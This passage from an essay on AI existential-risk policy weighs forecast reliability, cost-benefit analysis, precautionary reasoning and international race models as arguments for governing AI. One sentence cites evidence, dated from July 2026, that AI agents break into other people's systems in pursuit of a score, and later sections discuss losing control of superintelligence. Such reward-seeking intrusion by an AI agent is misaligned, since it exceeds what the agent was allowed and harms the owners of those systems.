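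Narayanan and Kapoor suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to study it and people worried about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. They acknowledge reasons why the estimates might be too low, but argue that the burden of proof falls on those who want governments to restrict people's freedom. A government that forbids companies to release their models openly, for example, has to give them reasons they can examine rather than someone else's hunch.

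### Deciding without a reliable number

Narayanan and Kapoor are right that nobody should put the survey median of 5% into a cost-benefit calculation as though someone had measured it. But that doesn't mean governments can do without estimates. A government that leaves AI development alone is also making a judgement that the danger is too small to justify the cost of restrictions. Ezra Karger, who helped run the 2022 tournament, argues in 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* that policymakers already rely on such forecasts without stating them, and that it is better to state them openly. *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor by a product manager at Metaculus, defends probabilities as one tool among several, alongside scenario planning.

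Narayanan and Kapoor also make this kind of judgement when they write that restricting AI development is likely to increase existential risk. As a reader commented under their essay, this is a confident claim about a subject on which they consider forecasts worthless. No one can be sure that restrictions raise the risk if it cannot be estimated.

Bengio puts the burden of proof on people who think there is nothing to worry about. He thinks they need very strong evidence, because the stakes are so high and there is a plausible account of how AI could cause disaster. He adds that they cannot describe a method for reliably controlling even current systems. On its own, this rule would be too demanding, since nobody can prove that a new technology will never cause a catastrophe. It is more reasonable when there is evidence for some of the steps in that account, and since July 2026 there has been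 evidence that AI agents will break into other people's systems in pursuit of a score. A better forecast would not settle who should bear the burden of proof, because that depends on what is fair and which mistakes are worse.

Even very rough estimates can help if every value in the range leads to the same decision. Both groups in the 2023 project could support a measure that is worth its cost whenever the risk exceeds 0.1%, although their estimates differed by a factor of more than 150. One sceptic similarly said that a 1% chance and a 25% chance of losing 60% of humanity should lead to the same policy. *The Economics of p(doom)* sets out scenarios with different levels of risk, without predicting which will occur, and considers how much a planner would pay to remove that risk.

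Narayanan and Kapoor recommend policies that suit a range of risk estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. A reader replied that such policies should also help if the risk is high. Shared research and incident reporting would be useful even if the risk is negligible, but they are unlikely to be enough if it is 20%. A prohibition on superintelligence might be worth almost any sacrifice if the risk is 20%, but it could mean giving up great benefits for very little if the risk is negligible. People who disagree about the size of the risk can therefore agree more easily on shared research and incident reporting than on a ban.

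## How large a risk would justify costly measures

Governments put a price on small reductions in the risk of death whenever they decide whether a road barrier or a pollution limit is worth its cost. Economists and philosophers have used the same method to assess whether a non-negligible probability of extinction from AI warrants costly prevention. Their answers differ widely, mostly because they disagree about whose lives count and how much AI would benefit people if it went well.

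### An ordinary cost-benefit calculation

The price comes from what people will pay for safety. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,420 to lower their risk of dying this year by one in 10,000. Together they would pay $14.2 million, and on average one fewer of them would die. Economists call this sum the value of a statistical life. *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the US Department of Transportation updates for prices and incomes, currently puts it at $14.2 million.

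At that rate, the lives of about 340 million Americans are worth $4.83 quadrillion. Suppose international governance would remove a tenth of the risk that AI kills everyone. The table uses the final risk estimates of the sceptical and concerned groups in the 2023 debate project, and treats the catastrophe they estimated as one that nobody survives.

| Risk without governance | Reduction in risk | Benefit to Americans |
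|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 0.012 percentage points | $579 billion |
| 20% | 2 percentage points | $97 trillion |

The American economy produces about $29 trillion a year, so the smaller benefit equals 2% of one year's output and the larger equals more than three years' output. A measure that cost $100 billion in total would be worth its cost on either estimate, while one that cost $5 trillion would be worth it only on the higher estimate.

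The example does not discount future benefits. Both estimates run to 2100, and American agencies value later benefits less, often by 3% or 7% a year. If the deaths would occur fifty years from now, the smaller benefit would fall from $579 billion to $132 billion at 3% and to $20 billion at 7%. The example also leaves out the cost of the rules. Rules that kept American output 1% lower for ten years would cost about $2.9 trillion, five times the smaller benefit before discounting. The "tenth" is also an assumption. If governance had a one-in-ten chance of achieving it and otherwise did nothing, both benefits would fall by a factor of ten, and badly designed rules could increase the danger.

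The larger figure also applies the value of a statistical life, which describes what people pay to avoid small risks, to a large reduction of two percentage points. That reduction would be worth $284,000 to each American, more than three times the country's annual output per person. Most people could not pay that, and each extra dollar is harder to give up as people have less income left. The $97 trillion therefore shows that the benefit would be enormous, but not that Americans would or should pay anything close to it.

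### The case from people alive today

In *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, Shulman and Thornley use this method to argue that the United States spends far too little on preventing disasters, even if future generations count for nothing. They consider catastrophes that kill at least five billion people. They take their probabilities mainly from the philosopher Toby Ord, who puts the risk over the next century at 10% for AI, 3% for engineered pandemics and 5% for full-scale nuclear war. Together these come to about 17% per century, or 1.85% per decade. The average American would then have roughly a 1% chance of dying in such a catastrophe within ten years, about ten times the chance of dying in a car accident.

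Shulman and Thornley propose a package of measures that includes prototype vaccines, monitoring of wastewater for new pathogens, steps to reduce nuclear risk, and research on AI safety and governance. They expect it to cost less than $400 billion over a decade and to lower the risk of catastrophe by at least 0.1 percentage points, which would save 181,500 American lives on average. Even at only $7 million per life, that is worth $1.27 trillion, or $646 billion after discounting at 7% for ten years. About 80% of the discounted benefit, or $517 billion, would go to Americans who are already alive, so the benefit to them alone exceeds the cost. Under assumptions that Shulman and Thornley consider more realistic, the total benefit is over twenty times the cost.

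Most of these choices work against Shulman and Thornley's conclusion, which makes it fairly robust. The weak point is the assumed 0.1-percentage-point reduction in risk. They defend it by asking readers to imagine a huge set of worlds like ours and agree that the package would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, but someone who thinks the total risk for the decade is below 0.1% would disagree.

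In this package, Shulman and Thornley allow up to $10 billion for AI safety and governance, about 3% of the costs they itemise, and nearly all the rest is for pandemics. The AI part is easy to justify by itself, since on their cautious assumptions $10 billion is worth spending if it lowers the risk of catastrophe by about one in 65,000. But the case for the package doesn't automatically extend to licensing or a prohibition, because research doesn't delay products or treatments, while licensing might and a prohibition certainly would.

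Shulman and Thornley give one reason for acting internationally. A measure that cost $1 trillion and lowered the risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the bill.

### What future generations add

Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), counts the future people who would never be born if humanity went extinct. If the Earth stays habitable for another billion years and supports a billion people at a time, each living about a century, there could be 10¹⁶ future lives. Lowering the risk of existential catastrophe by one millionth of one percentage point would then save 100 million lives on average. Bostrom considers this estimate conservative because it excludes space settlement and minds that run on computers.

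Bostrom borrows a comparison from the philosopher Derek Parfit between peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit believed that most people see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because only the second destroys humanity's future. The last 1% of deaths makes up one hundredth of the loss if only present people count, but nearly all of it for Bostrom, who also counts future people. His argument therefore gives governments a reason to treat extinction as a separate problem from other mass deaths, and to spend far more on preventing it than present people would for their own benefit.

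Shulman and Thornley think this is why a democratic government can't act on the argument. A government that followed it would have reason to raise taxes, cut pensions and medical care, build sealed underground colonies, and hold back any technology with even a slight chance of ending civilisation. Most voters would soon withdraw their support. There are also moral objections to imposing a policy that the public rejects.

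They add that such a government would gain little extra safety, because the best measures already pass an ordinary cost-benefit test and each new measure reduces the benefit of the next. Suppose there is a 10% chance that an engineered pathogen escapes and a 10% chance that an escape leads to an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Safer laboratories that halve the first chance cut the total by half a percentage point. If early detection has already halved the second chance, the same laboratories cut it by only a quarter of a point. This argument is persuasive for laboratories and vaccines but less so for AI, where some people believe that only a halt would work. If they are right, the cheap measures would leave most of the risk in place, and the two arguments would lead to very different policies.

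Voters care about the future to some extent. Shulman and Thornley cite a survey in which 23% of people judged extinction uniquely bad compared with near-extinction. The share rose to 50% when the researchers prompted people to consider the long-term consequences, and to 77% when they also asked them to suppose that future life would be much better than life today. Shulman and Thornley want governments to count what citizens would willingly pay for such concerns. If each American paid $5 a year, the country could spend $1.65 billion a year on refuges where survivors of a disaster might rebuild.

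Bostrom's rule of thumb, "maxipok", is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it to people acting out of impersonal concern for humanity, not as a binding rule for governments. Even some who share that concern reject it. Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that many other ways of improving the long-term future have comparable expected value.

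### Growth against survival

None of these calculations puts the benefits of AI on the other side of the scale. Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, does. Charles Jones, an economist at Stanford, imagines an AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year but carries a chance δ of killing everyone in each year of use. Society should keep using it until

v(c) = g / δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c)

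Here g is the growth rate, c is consumption per person, u(c) is the well-being it brings, and u′(c) is the well-being from one more dollar. The quantity v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. It is about 6 for the average American, whose year of life is worth about $250,000 and whose yearly consumption is about $40,000. As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them and extra income worth less, so at some point the gamble is no longer worth taking.

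When that happens depends on how quickly extra income loses its value, which economists describe with a number, γ. If γ is 1, every doubling of income adds the same amount of well-being. If γ is 2, each doubling adds half as much as the one before, and well-being has a ceiling. In Jones's model with γ at 2, the average American today has a well-being of 6 and the ceiling is 7, so even infinite income could raise that well-being by only a sixth.

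In Jones's model, if the yearly risk of extinction is 1% and γ is 1, society should run the AI for 40 years, which would make people 55 times as rich but carry a one-in-three chance of extinction. With the same yearly risk and γ at 2, society should stop after four and a half years, when people are 57% richer and the accumulated risk is 4%. If the yearly risk is 2%, society should not run the AI at all, for either value of γ. Jones says he made up the yearly risks to show how the trade-off works.

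In the second version of his model, AI brings a single, immediate risk of extinction. He calculates the highest risk worth taking, so he doesn't have to guess the actual risk. He assumes that without AI, incomes would grow by 2% a year and people would live for 100 years on average.

| How fast extra income loses value | 10% growth, same lifespans | 10% growth, lifespans double | Infinite income, same lifespans |
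|---|---|---|---|
| Slowly (γ = 1.01) | 35% | 57% | 93% |
| Faster (γ = 2) | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% |
| Faster still (γ = 3) | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% |

Jones finds the top row unappealing, since a planner with γ at 1 or below would accept any risk short of certain extinction in return for infinite income. Many economists also favour values of γ above 1. On the lower rows, wealth alone justifies a risk of only a few per cent, but longer lives justify a risk of more than 25 per cent. In the model, extra years of life don't lose value the way extra income does, and they are measured in the same units as the loss from extinction. Someone who thinks AI will mainly make people richer should therefore be much more cautious than someone who expects it to cure ageing.

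Caring more about the distant future can lower or raise the acceptable risk. With infinite income and γ at 2, reducing discounting to a very low level lowers the limit from 7.1% to 3.1% if lifespans stay the same. If lifespans double, it raises the limit from 30% to 91%, because so many future people would enjoy the longer lives.

Jones concedes that the model leaves out spending on safety and the option of waiting until AI is less dangerous. It also treats a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people, which many would reject. Houlden, in *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024), extended the model to include pauses. After the code was corrected in August 2025, a pause was the best choice in some cases.

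In a later paper, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) assumes that AI will arrive anyway and asks how much to spend on making it safer. He begins with Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of about 0.3% and led Americans to give up nearly 4% of a year's output. He then supposes that AI poses a 1% risk of extinction over ten years, that spending can remove at most half of this risk, and that spending a full year's output would remove a quarter of it. Under these assumptions, even if people care only about themselves, the best policy is to spend 15.8% of output every year for the decade. The figure is 8.3% if the risk is 0.5%, and 23.2% if it is 2%. Valuing future people as though they were one more population the size of today's raises the main figure to 29.5%, which is still far below the unlimited sacrifice that Bostrom's numbers could be used to justify.

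At a risk of 0.1%, the best amount to spend is zero. It was also zero in a third of the ten million simulations that Jones ran with varied assumptions, although the average was 8.1% of output. By his formula, spending becomes worthwhile at a risk of very roughly 0.3%. The apparent conflict with Shulman and Thornley, for whom tiny reductions in risk are worth billions, comes from different assumptions about what the first dollars achieve. Jones assumes that safety spending works only moderately well from the start, whereas a neglected field may have some cheap and very effective projects. Nobody has measured which is true of AI safety.

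### When nobody knows the probability

All these models require a probability, and the estimates for AI are poor. Precautionary principles are meant for such cases. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein has long attacked the strong version, under which regulators must prevent any possible harm without waiting for proof. Sunstein (2003) wrote that, read literally, it "leads in no direction at all", because regulation and inaction both carry risks. Applied to AI, it would forbid both building a system that might kill everyone and imposing a ban that might deprive sick people of a cure.

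In *The Catastrophic Harm Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2006) defends the narrower rule that when catastrophe is possible, it makes sense to take precautions against the worst case. His three reasons are that people sometimes underestimate the expected loss from a catastrophe, that politicians delay without good reason when the costs come now and the benefits much later, and that risk differs from uncertainty, where people cannot assign probabilities. The first two are compatible with cost-benefit analysis, since they are reasons to expect governments to do it badly, but the third calls for a different method.

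The best-known method for making decisions under uncertainty is maximin, which means choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad. If the worst result of unrestricted AI is extinction and the worst result of a ban is slower growth, maximin favours the ban, however unlikely extinction may be. But humanity could still die out in other ways under a ban. Bostrom points out that extinction is a possible outcome of any choice, so people following maximin would act as if it were about to happen and "start partying as if there were no tomorrow". The philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suited only unusual situations, including ones where people care little about gains above a secure minimum, a condition that is hard to apply to AI because it might save their lives.

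Precaution can help governments decide which mistakes to prefer, but not how much to sacrifice to avoid them. A government can lift a restriction that turns out to be unnecessary, but extinction is irreversible. This difference supports measures that keep options open, such as the ability to pause, more strongly than it supports a permanent ban.

### Tiny probabilities of vast losses

If the stakes are high enough, multiplying them by even an extremely small probability gives a large number. Bostrom mentions a possible 10⁵² future lives if minds can run on computers. If that estimate has a 1% chance of being right, a policy that lowered the risk of extinction by one part in 10⁴⁰ would be worth ten billion lives in expectation, more than everyone now alive. By this reasoning, someone with a far-fetched scheme to prevent extinction could justify asking for any amount of money.

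Some philosophers accept the reasoning. In *Global Priority Setting and Existential Risk*, Beckstead defends maximising expected value in one-off gambles with low probabilities and high stakes, which is one of the ethical assumptions he identifies behind the argument from future generations. Others question the numbers, including David Thorstad, whose doubts about power-seeking AI came up earlier. He argues in *Mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* that estimates of this kind are inflated. They certainly depend on how likely humanity is to die out later from other causes. Bostrom's 10¹⁶ lives require humanity to last a billion years. If other causes bring a one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction every century, humanity can expect to last about a thousand more centuries, which at a billion people each is 10¹² lives. Reducing the risk by Bostrom's millionth of a percentage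 point would then save an expected 10,000 lives instead of 100 million.

The objection is much weaker against the argument based on present lives, because the number of people alive limits the stakes. Lowering the risk by one in a billion is worth about $4.8 million to Americans, so a claim to achieve that reduction can't justify asking them for more. The probabilities in the AI debate are also not absurdly small. A tenth of the sceptics' 0.12% is about one in 8,300, slightly more than the one in 10,000 that researchers often use when they ask people what they would pay for safety.

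### Lives lost by waiting

Bostrom himself has since made the strongest case against long delays, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026). He considers only people who already exist, 170,000 of whom die every day, and compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise kill the patient. Suppose people have 40 years left on average, and would have 1,400 if a successful superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once raises life expectancy when (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which means any x below 97%. If AI added only 20 years, the limit would be 33%.

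These figures compare launching now with never launching, an option few people propose. When Bostrom assumes that safety improves during a delay, his results are less extreme. If the risk starts at 20% and falls by a tenth each year, the best wait is about eight months, or 2.6 years if people discount the future at 3%. If the risk starts at 50%, the best wait is 9.4 years, or 11.3 years with the same discounting. At 5%, it is best not to wait unless safety research is progressing much faster. In many of his scenarios, the best plan is to develop AGI quickly and then pause briefly before using it widely, because researchers would learn most from studying the real system.

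The objection is right that some people would die because of a delay. About 62 million people, or roughly 0.75% of humanity, die each year. If AI would have saved all of them immediately, a year's delay would have to lower the risk of extinction by more than about 0.75 percentage points to save more lives than it lost. But no medicine reaches everyone in its first year, and nobody knows whether superintelligence would cure ageing. If it only made people richer, Jones's lower limits would apply.

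Maximising average life expectancy is also an odd goal. Bostrom notes that few people would stake their lives on a coin toss to double their remaining years, and accounting for this caution lengthens the best delay before launching superintelligence in some cases. A commenter on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* complained that the calculation assumes away almost all the moral and practical problems. Bostrom replied that the interests of existing people may be one part of a more plausible view, but that he would not endorse a view based on them alone. His model implies that older people should favour an earlier launch, but the mathematician Olle Häggström, who is 58, is unpersuaded. In *Full speed ahead*, he calls the accelerationism he finds in the paper "abhorrent" and fears that AI might kill him before he turns 65.

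### Better-understood dangers

A finance minister might accept all of this and still prefer to spend the money on something with a track record. Shulman and Thornley's case for pandemic measures partly meets that objection. They estimate that preventing another Covid-19 would be enough to justify the measures they propose. Covid-19 cost the United States about $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. AI has no comparable record, so the case for spending on it relies on forecasts of something unprecedented.

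Their general reply is that a government should fund everything whose benefits exceed its costs, so it need not choose between vaccines and AI safety. Their package costs about $2.2 million for each American life saved, far below the $14.2 million that the Department of Transportation is willing to pay. But real budgets are limited, so it matters which programmes save lives for less money. If the package saved five million lives worldwide on average (0.1% of five billion), each would cost $80,000, probably well above the cost per life saved of the cheapest health programmes in poor countries. Someone who cares equally about everyone alive today, and not about future generations, might reasonably fund those programmes first. This objection is weaker against rules than against spending, because a licensing requirement costs the treasury little and most of its burden falls on AI companies and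 their customers.

### Which risks justify which measures

Reversing the worked example gives the smallest risk that would justify a measure's cost. The calculation depends on costs and effects that nobody has measured, so the inputs below are invented and only illustrate the method. They cover American lives and costs over ten years, without discounting.

| Measure | Assumed cost | Assumed share of risk removed | Risk over ten years at which it breaks even |
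|---|---|---|---|
| Shared science and incident reporting | $1 billion | 1% | 0.002% |
| Common testing standards | $10 billion | 2% | 0.01% |
| Licensing with international verification | $290 billion (0.1% of output) | 10% | 0.06% |
| Prohibition on superintelligence | $14.5 trillion (5% of output) | 50% | 0.6% |

If spread evenly up to 2100, the sceptics' 0.12% risk would be about 0.016% per decade. That is enough to justify shared science and, just barely, testing standards, but not licensing. The concerned group's 20% would be about 2.7% per decade, enough to justify every measure in the table. Different inputs would change these thresholds. For example, if licensing removed only a hundredth of the risk, it would break even at 0.6%, the same as the prohibition.

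The last row is the least secure, because it counts only lost income as the cost of a prohibition. On Jones's figures with γ at 2 or 3, if AI would only make people richer, giving it up permanently makes sense when the one-off risk of extinction exceeds 2–5%. If AI would double lifespans, the risk has to exceed about 27–29%, which is higher than even the concerned group's 20%. A temporary ban can be justified at a lower risk, provided that safety improves while it lasts. In Bostrom's model, a risk of 20% justifies waiting months or a few years, but if safety made no progress in that time, it would be better to launch at once.

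## Why national measures may not be enough

A government can think a measure is well worth its cost and still leave other countries to pay for it. If the United States halved the risk of extinction, people in Brazil would be safer too, whether or not Brazil had contributed. Economists call such a benefit a global public good, because nobody can exclude a country from it and one country's safety doesn't reduce another's.

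Countries that count only their own citizens will spend too little. Suppose a measure costs $100 billion and saves 100,000 lives worldwide on average, or $1 million per life. A country with 1% of the world's people that paid for it alone would save 1,000 of its own citizens, at $100 million each. Even the United States, with about 4%, would pay roughly $24 million per American life, well above the official US value of $14.2 million per life. The measure is worth its cost to all countries together, but no country would save enough of its own citizens to justify paying for it alone.

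Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues (2025), in *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, look to climate change, nuclear safety and global health for lessons about AI. Public goods differ in how many countries have to help, and AI Impacts' *Friendly AI as a global public good* (2016) classifies them using categories from the economist Scott Barrett. Limiting climate change depends on the total effort of all countries. Deflecting an asteroid takes a "single best effort", which one capable country could make by itself. Resources' *Why we need to focus on global public goods* argues that if an asteroid were due to hit the Earth in 25 years, the incentive to act would be so strong that somebody would pay. Countries supply nuclear non-proliferation by refraining from something many of them have reason to do, which AI Impacts calls "mutual restraint".

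AI safety belongs in more than one category. A single best effort could be enough to learn how to align a superintelligence, since one country could discover a method and publish it. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, point out that no state wants its rivals to lose control of such a system, so each has a reason to share what it learns. During the Cold War, the United States gave the Soviet Union information about devices that hinder the unauthorised use of nuclear weapons.

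Avoiding a dangerous system requires every developer to refrain from building it, because one reckless developer could undo everyone else's caution. If ten developers each had an independent 5% chance of wrongly deciding that a dangerous system was safe, there would be about a 40% chance that at least one would go ahead. An alignment method that made AI slower or more expensive would also require mutual restraint, because each developer would be tempted to leave it out. The premise that states cannot prevent a catastrophe by acting alone is therefore much stronger for limits on development than for research.

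### Why competitors skip precautions

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability c between 0 and μ, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins, so precautions slow a team down. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e. The "enmity" e is 0 if the team doesn't care who wins, and 1 if it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

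Suppose there are n teams, and none knows anyone's capability, including its own. A team that reduces its safety by a tiny amount, ε, raises its chance of winning by ε/μ, and winning instead of a rival is worth s × e. But the team would have won one time in n anyway, and in those cases it now has a slightly higher chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. The teams settle at the level of safety where the gain equals the loss:

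s = μ / (e × n)

If the formula gives more than 1, the teams choose complete safety. With two teams, and μ and e both at 1, safety is 0.5 and the chance of disaster is 50%. With five teams and the same values, the chance is 80%. If there are two teams and their enmity (e) falls to 0.5, they choose complete safety and the risk falls to zero.

Surprisingly, the danger can rise when teams know more about one another. These are the chances of disaster for two teams with an enmity of 1, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas:

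| What each team knows | Skipping precautions matters a lot (μ = 1) | Skipping precautions matters less (μ = 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 33% |
| Both teams' capabilities | 67% | 42% |

When a leading team knows that its rival is close behind, it cuts its precautions until the rival could overtake it only by taking too great a risk. A team that doesn't know how close its rivals are has no particular reason to think the race is close.

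The high figures depend on an enmity of 1, meaning that teams consider losing the race as bad as a disaster. That is a strange assumption if the disaster is extinction, though officials might hold a similar view if they thought a rival's victory would mean permanent subjugation. The teams could also be companies in the same country, so the model shows why competitors may need a common rule but not that the rule has to be international.

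### Two states and a catastrophe

A simpler example shows the role of the states' beliefs. Two equally capable states are trying to build AGI. The first to succeed gains 20, and each state loses 100 if there is a catastrophe. The probability of a catastrophe is 2% if both are careful, 10% if only one rushes and 15% if both rush. If both are careful or both rush, each has an even chance of winning, but a state that rushes always beats a careful one.

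If both are careful, each expects 10 (half of 20) minus 2 (2% of 100), which is 8. The second column shows the other results, and the third shows the results if a catastrophe causes a loss of 300.

| Choices | Catastrophe costs each state 100 | Catastrophe costs each state 300 |
|---|---|---|
| Both careful | 8 each | 4 each |
| One rushes | 10 for the one that rushes, −10 for the careful one | −10 for the one that rushes, −30 for the careful one |
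| Both rush | −5 each | −35 each |

At a cost of 100, a state does better by rushing whether the other is careful (10 instead of 8) or rushes (−5 instead of −10). Both therefore rush and get −5, although both could have had 8 by being careful. This is a prisoner's dilemma. The states need an agreement that somebody can enforce, because each would gain by breaking a promise to be careful.

If the loss is set at 300, each state does better by being cautious, whether the other state is cautious (4 instead of −10) or not (−30 instead of −35), so neither needs a treaty to make it cautious. Tripling the probabilities instead of the loss has the same effect, so a state that put the risks at 6%, 30% and 45% would also choose caution.

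Rushing is always the better choice when the loss from a catastrophe is below 125, and caution is always better when it is above 200. Between those figures, each state prefers to do whatever the other does. At 150, for example, a state gets 7 if both are careful and 5 if it rushes ahead of a careful rival, but it would still rush if it expected the other to. In this range, an agreement only has to assure each state that the other will be careful, which is much easier than stopping states that want to cheat.

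Whether states need an agreement, and what kind, thus depends on how strongly each believes in the risk. This complicates the argument for governance, because the more firmly governments accept that AGI could cause a catastrophe, the less they need an international rule to make them careful.

However, the two states may disagree about how much harm a catastrophe would do. If one puts it at 300 and the other at 100, the first will be careful and the second will rush. By their own estimates, the worried state then gets −30 and the doubter gets 10. If both were careful, the worried state would be better off by 34 and the doubter worse off by only 2, so the worried state could offer trade or technology in return for restraint and still benefit. Countries outside the race have a simpler interest in an agreement. They face a risk of 2% to 15% with no chance of the prize, and their domestic laws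 can't make the competitors more careful.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, found the same three possibilities in a more realistic model, in which two firms can change speed at any time and safety research advances at a fixed rate. The firms risk disaster whenever AI capabilities get ahead of safety. When this risk is low, they race. When it is intermediate, they may either race or hold back. When it is high, racing is no longer an equilibrium, because at least one firm would gain by changing its own behaviour. Fudenberg and Koh think the results might also apply to the United States and China. But the firms in their model agree about how dangerous AI is, unlike real governments and companies.

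### Is there a race between states?

Dasdan (2025), in *The Tragedy of Productivity*, compares the AI race with competition between firms that use higher productivity to produce more instead of shortening the working week. He argues that AI development plausibly meets his five conditions: several independent actors, choices that harm others, an advantage to pressing ahead whatever the others do, a shared preference for everyone holding back over everyone accelerating, and obstacles to enforcement. A developer may capture the market if it accelerates while its competitors hold back, and may become obsolete if it holds back while they accelerate.

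Dasdan thinks voluntary restraint is fragile for this reason. He expects strict national rules to drive development to less cautious countries, a move that is easier for software than for factories. But he also doubts treaties would work, because developers could hide training runs and no world authority could punish them. His argument therefore supports the claim that national measures are inadequate more strongly than the claim that international ones would work.

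In November 2026 Dasdan corrected the paper's main theorem. In earlier versions he had said the theorem established that the bad outcome persists, but he now presents this as a hypothesis. He also concedes that the AI race may be a reassurance problem, as in the middle range of the two-state example, rather than a prisoner's dilemma.

Repetition could help keep both states careful. If they faced the same choice every year, each could promise to be careful until it caught the other rushing, and to rush forever after that. With a cost of 100, a state that cheated would gain 2 for one year, then lose 13 every year once the other state noticed. By Dasdan's formula, certain detection would keep both states careful if each valued next year's results at 13% or more of this year's. If a cheat had only a one-in-ten chance of being caught each year, that threshold would rise to 61%. This method works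 for a long series of moderate advances, but it fails at the last step, because a state that expects to win permanently this year has no reason to fear retaliation next year.

Dasdan's argument that everyone would prefer restraint relies heavily on existential risk, because without it a likely winner might prefer to race. He also considers a case in which governments and companies largely ignore that risk. Competition could still be wasteful, with laboratories duplicating one another's research, outbidding one another for staff and building data centres that better algorithms make less valuable. For this case he lowers his grades for two of the five conditions from "extreme" to "high", which gives a score of about 1,585 on his "Tragedy Index". The score is based on his own judgements rather than measurements. He accepts that duplicated spending is a collective failure only if every competitor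 would prefer to coordinate. Customers may benefit from the same competition through cheaper and better products, so waste is a much weaker reason for restraint than existential risk.

Rendall and colleagues warn that if the United States or China starts a race with the other, it might lose. Racing might also cause a war, because AI could shorten the time for decisions in a crisis, encourage states to automate nuclear launches, and make each side fear that the other was about to gain a decisive advantage. Taiwan, which makes a large share of the world's advanced chips, is already a possible cause of conflict. They acknowledge that leaders may be reluctant to attack a nuclear-armed rival over a technology that still sounds like science fiction.

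The third danger is that humans lose control of superintelligence, in which case no country wins. A race leaves less time for alignment research, encourages secrecy and makes it harder for rivals to cooperate on safety. The first two dangers would be reasons to avoid a race even if superintelligence posed no threat of extinction.

But Rendall and colleagues doubt that the race has begun. They write that China doesn't yet appear determined to reach superintelligence first, and that neither country shows the secrecy of the nuclear arms race. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exports of advanced chips to China, which a country in a desperate race would be unlikely to do. Much of the talk of a race comes from American technology companies with an interest in avoiding regulation. This evidence is limited, because outsiders might not know about a secret Chinese programme.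 If Rendall and colleagues are right, American caution is less dangerous than advocates of racing say, and American acceleration might start the race they fear. Rendall and colleagues recommend that the United States work on safety both alone and with other countries.

### When one company holds back

Leaders of AI companies describe a similar problem. At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis whether he would advocate a pause if he knew that every competitor would pause too. He replied, "I think so." Dario Amodei responded that he would prefer that too, but that it was "very hard to have an enforceable agreement" (both quoted in Fudenberg and Koh, 2026, *Racing to Ruin*).

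In September 2026 Amodei called for slower development of AI, so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Fudenberg and Koh note in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* that Hassabis, Sam Altman and Elon Musk soon backed the idea. A company risks much less by supporting a slowdown for everyone than by slowing down alone, which might let a rival take the lead.

*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) compares restraint by one laboratory with a rule for all of them. In its model, three laboratories progress from AI that automates software engineering for machine learning to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. When they race, this takes 18 months and carries a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common rule that limits how much computing power each devotes to capability research, it takes 69 months and the chance falls to about 4%. If only one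 laboratory adopts the slower pace, the others slow down only partly, and the industry gets only part of the benefit.

Gan took the 18 months and the 75% from an example by the AI Futures Project and describes his numbers as illustrative, but the reasons for the gap are more general. A laboratory that speeds up improves its chance of winning but bears only part of the extra danger. Devoting a smaller share of computing power to capability research also adds little time, because total computing power keeps growing. If the laboratories halve that share from 50% to 25%, the period lasts 22 months instead of 18.

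Safety commitments don't necessarily remove the incentive to develop AI quickly. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which five AI developers and the chip maker Nvidia signed on 29 September 2026, commits them to safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects the race to continue as fast as before. In his model, making every laboratory use 25% of its computing power for safety would reduce the risk from 75% to about 54%, a much smaller reduction than if the laboratories slowed down together.

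More openness might help companies trust one another. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh find that restraint is harder to sustain when companies can hide new capabilities for a while, since a company that cheats can build a lead before others respond. Armstrong and colleagues seem to reach the opposite conclusion, that more information often raises the danger, because the teams in their model choose their precautions once and can use information only to judge how close the race is. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, companies can respond to a rival's restraint with their own. Openness is therefore most useful when companies can change course after seeing what their rivals do.

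*Racing to Ruin*, by Fudenberg and Koh, models two firms that each suspect the other might never stop, whatever the danger. If trust is low enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, faster detection can at first make matters worse, because each firm prefers to wait for proof that the other has stopped before stopping itself.

### The case for national measures

Gan's common rule has to bind three laboratories, Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. All three are American, so one government might have authority over them. A US licensing law could apply to all three without a treaty, and American courts and inspectors could enforce it. China, the other leading country in AI, could regulate its own companies. If so few governments matter, the comparison with climate change exaggerates the difficulty, since almost every country's emissions affect the climate.

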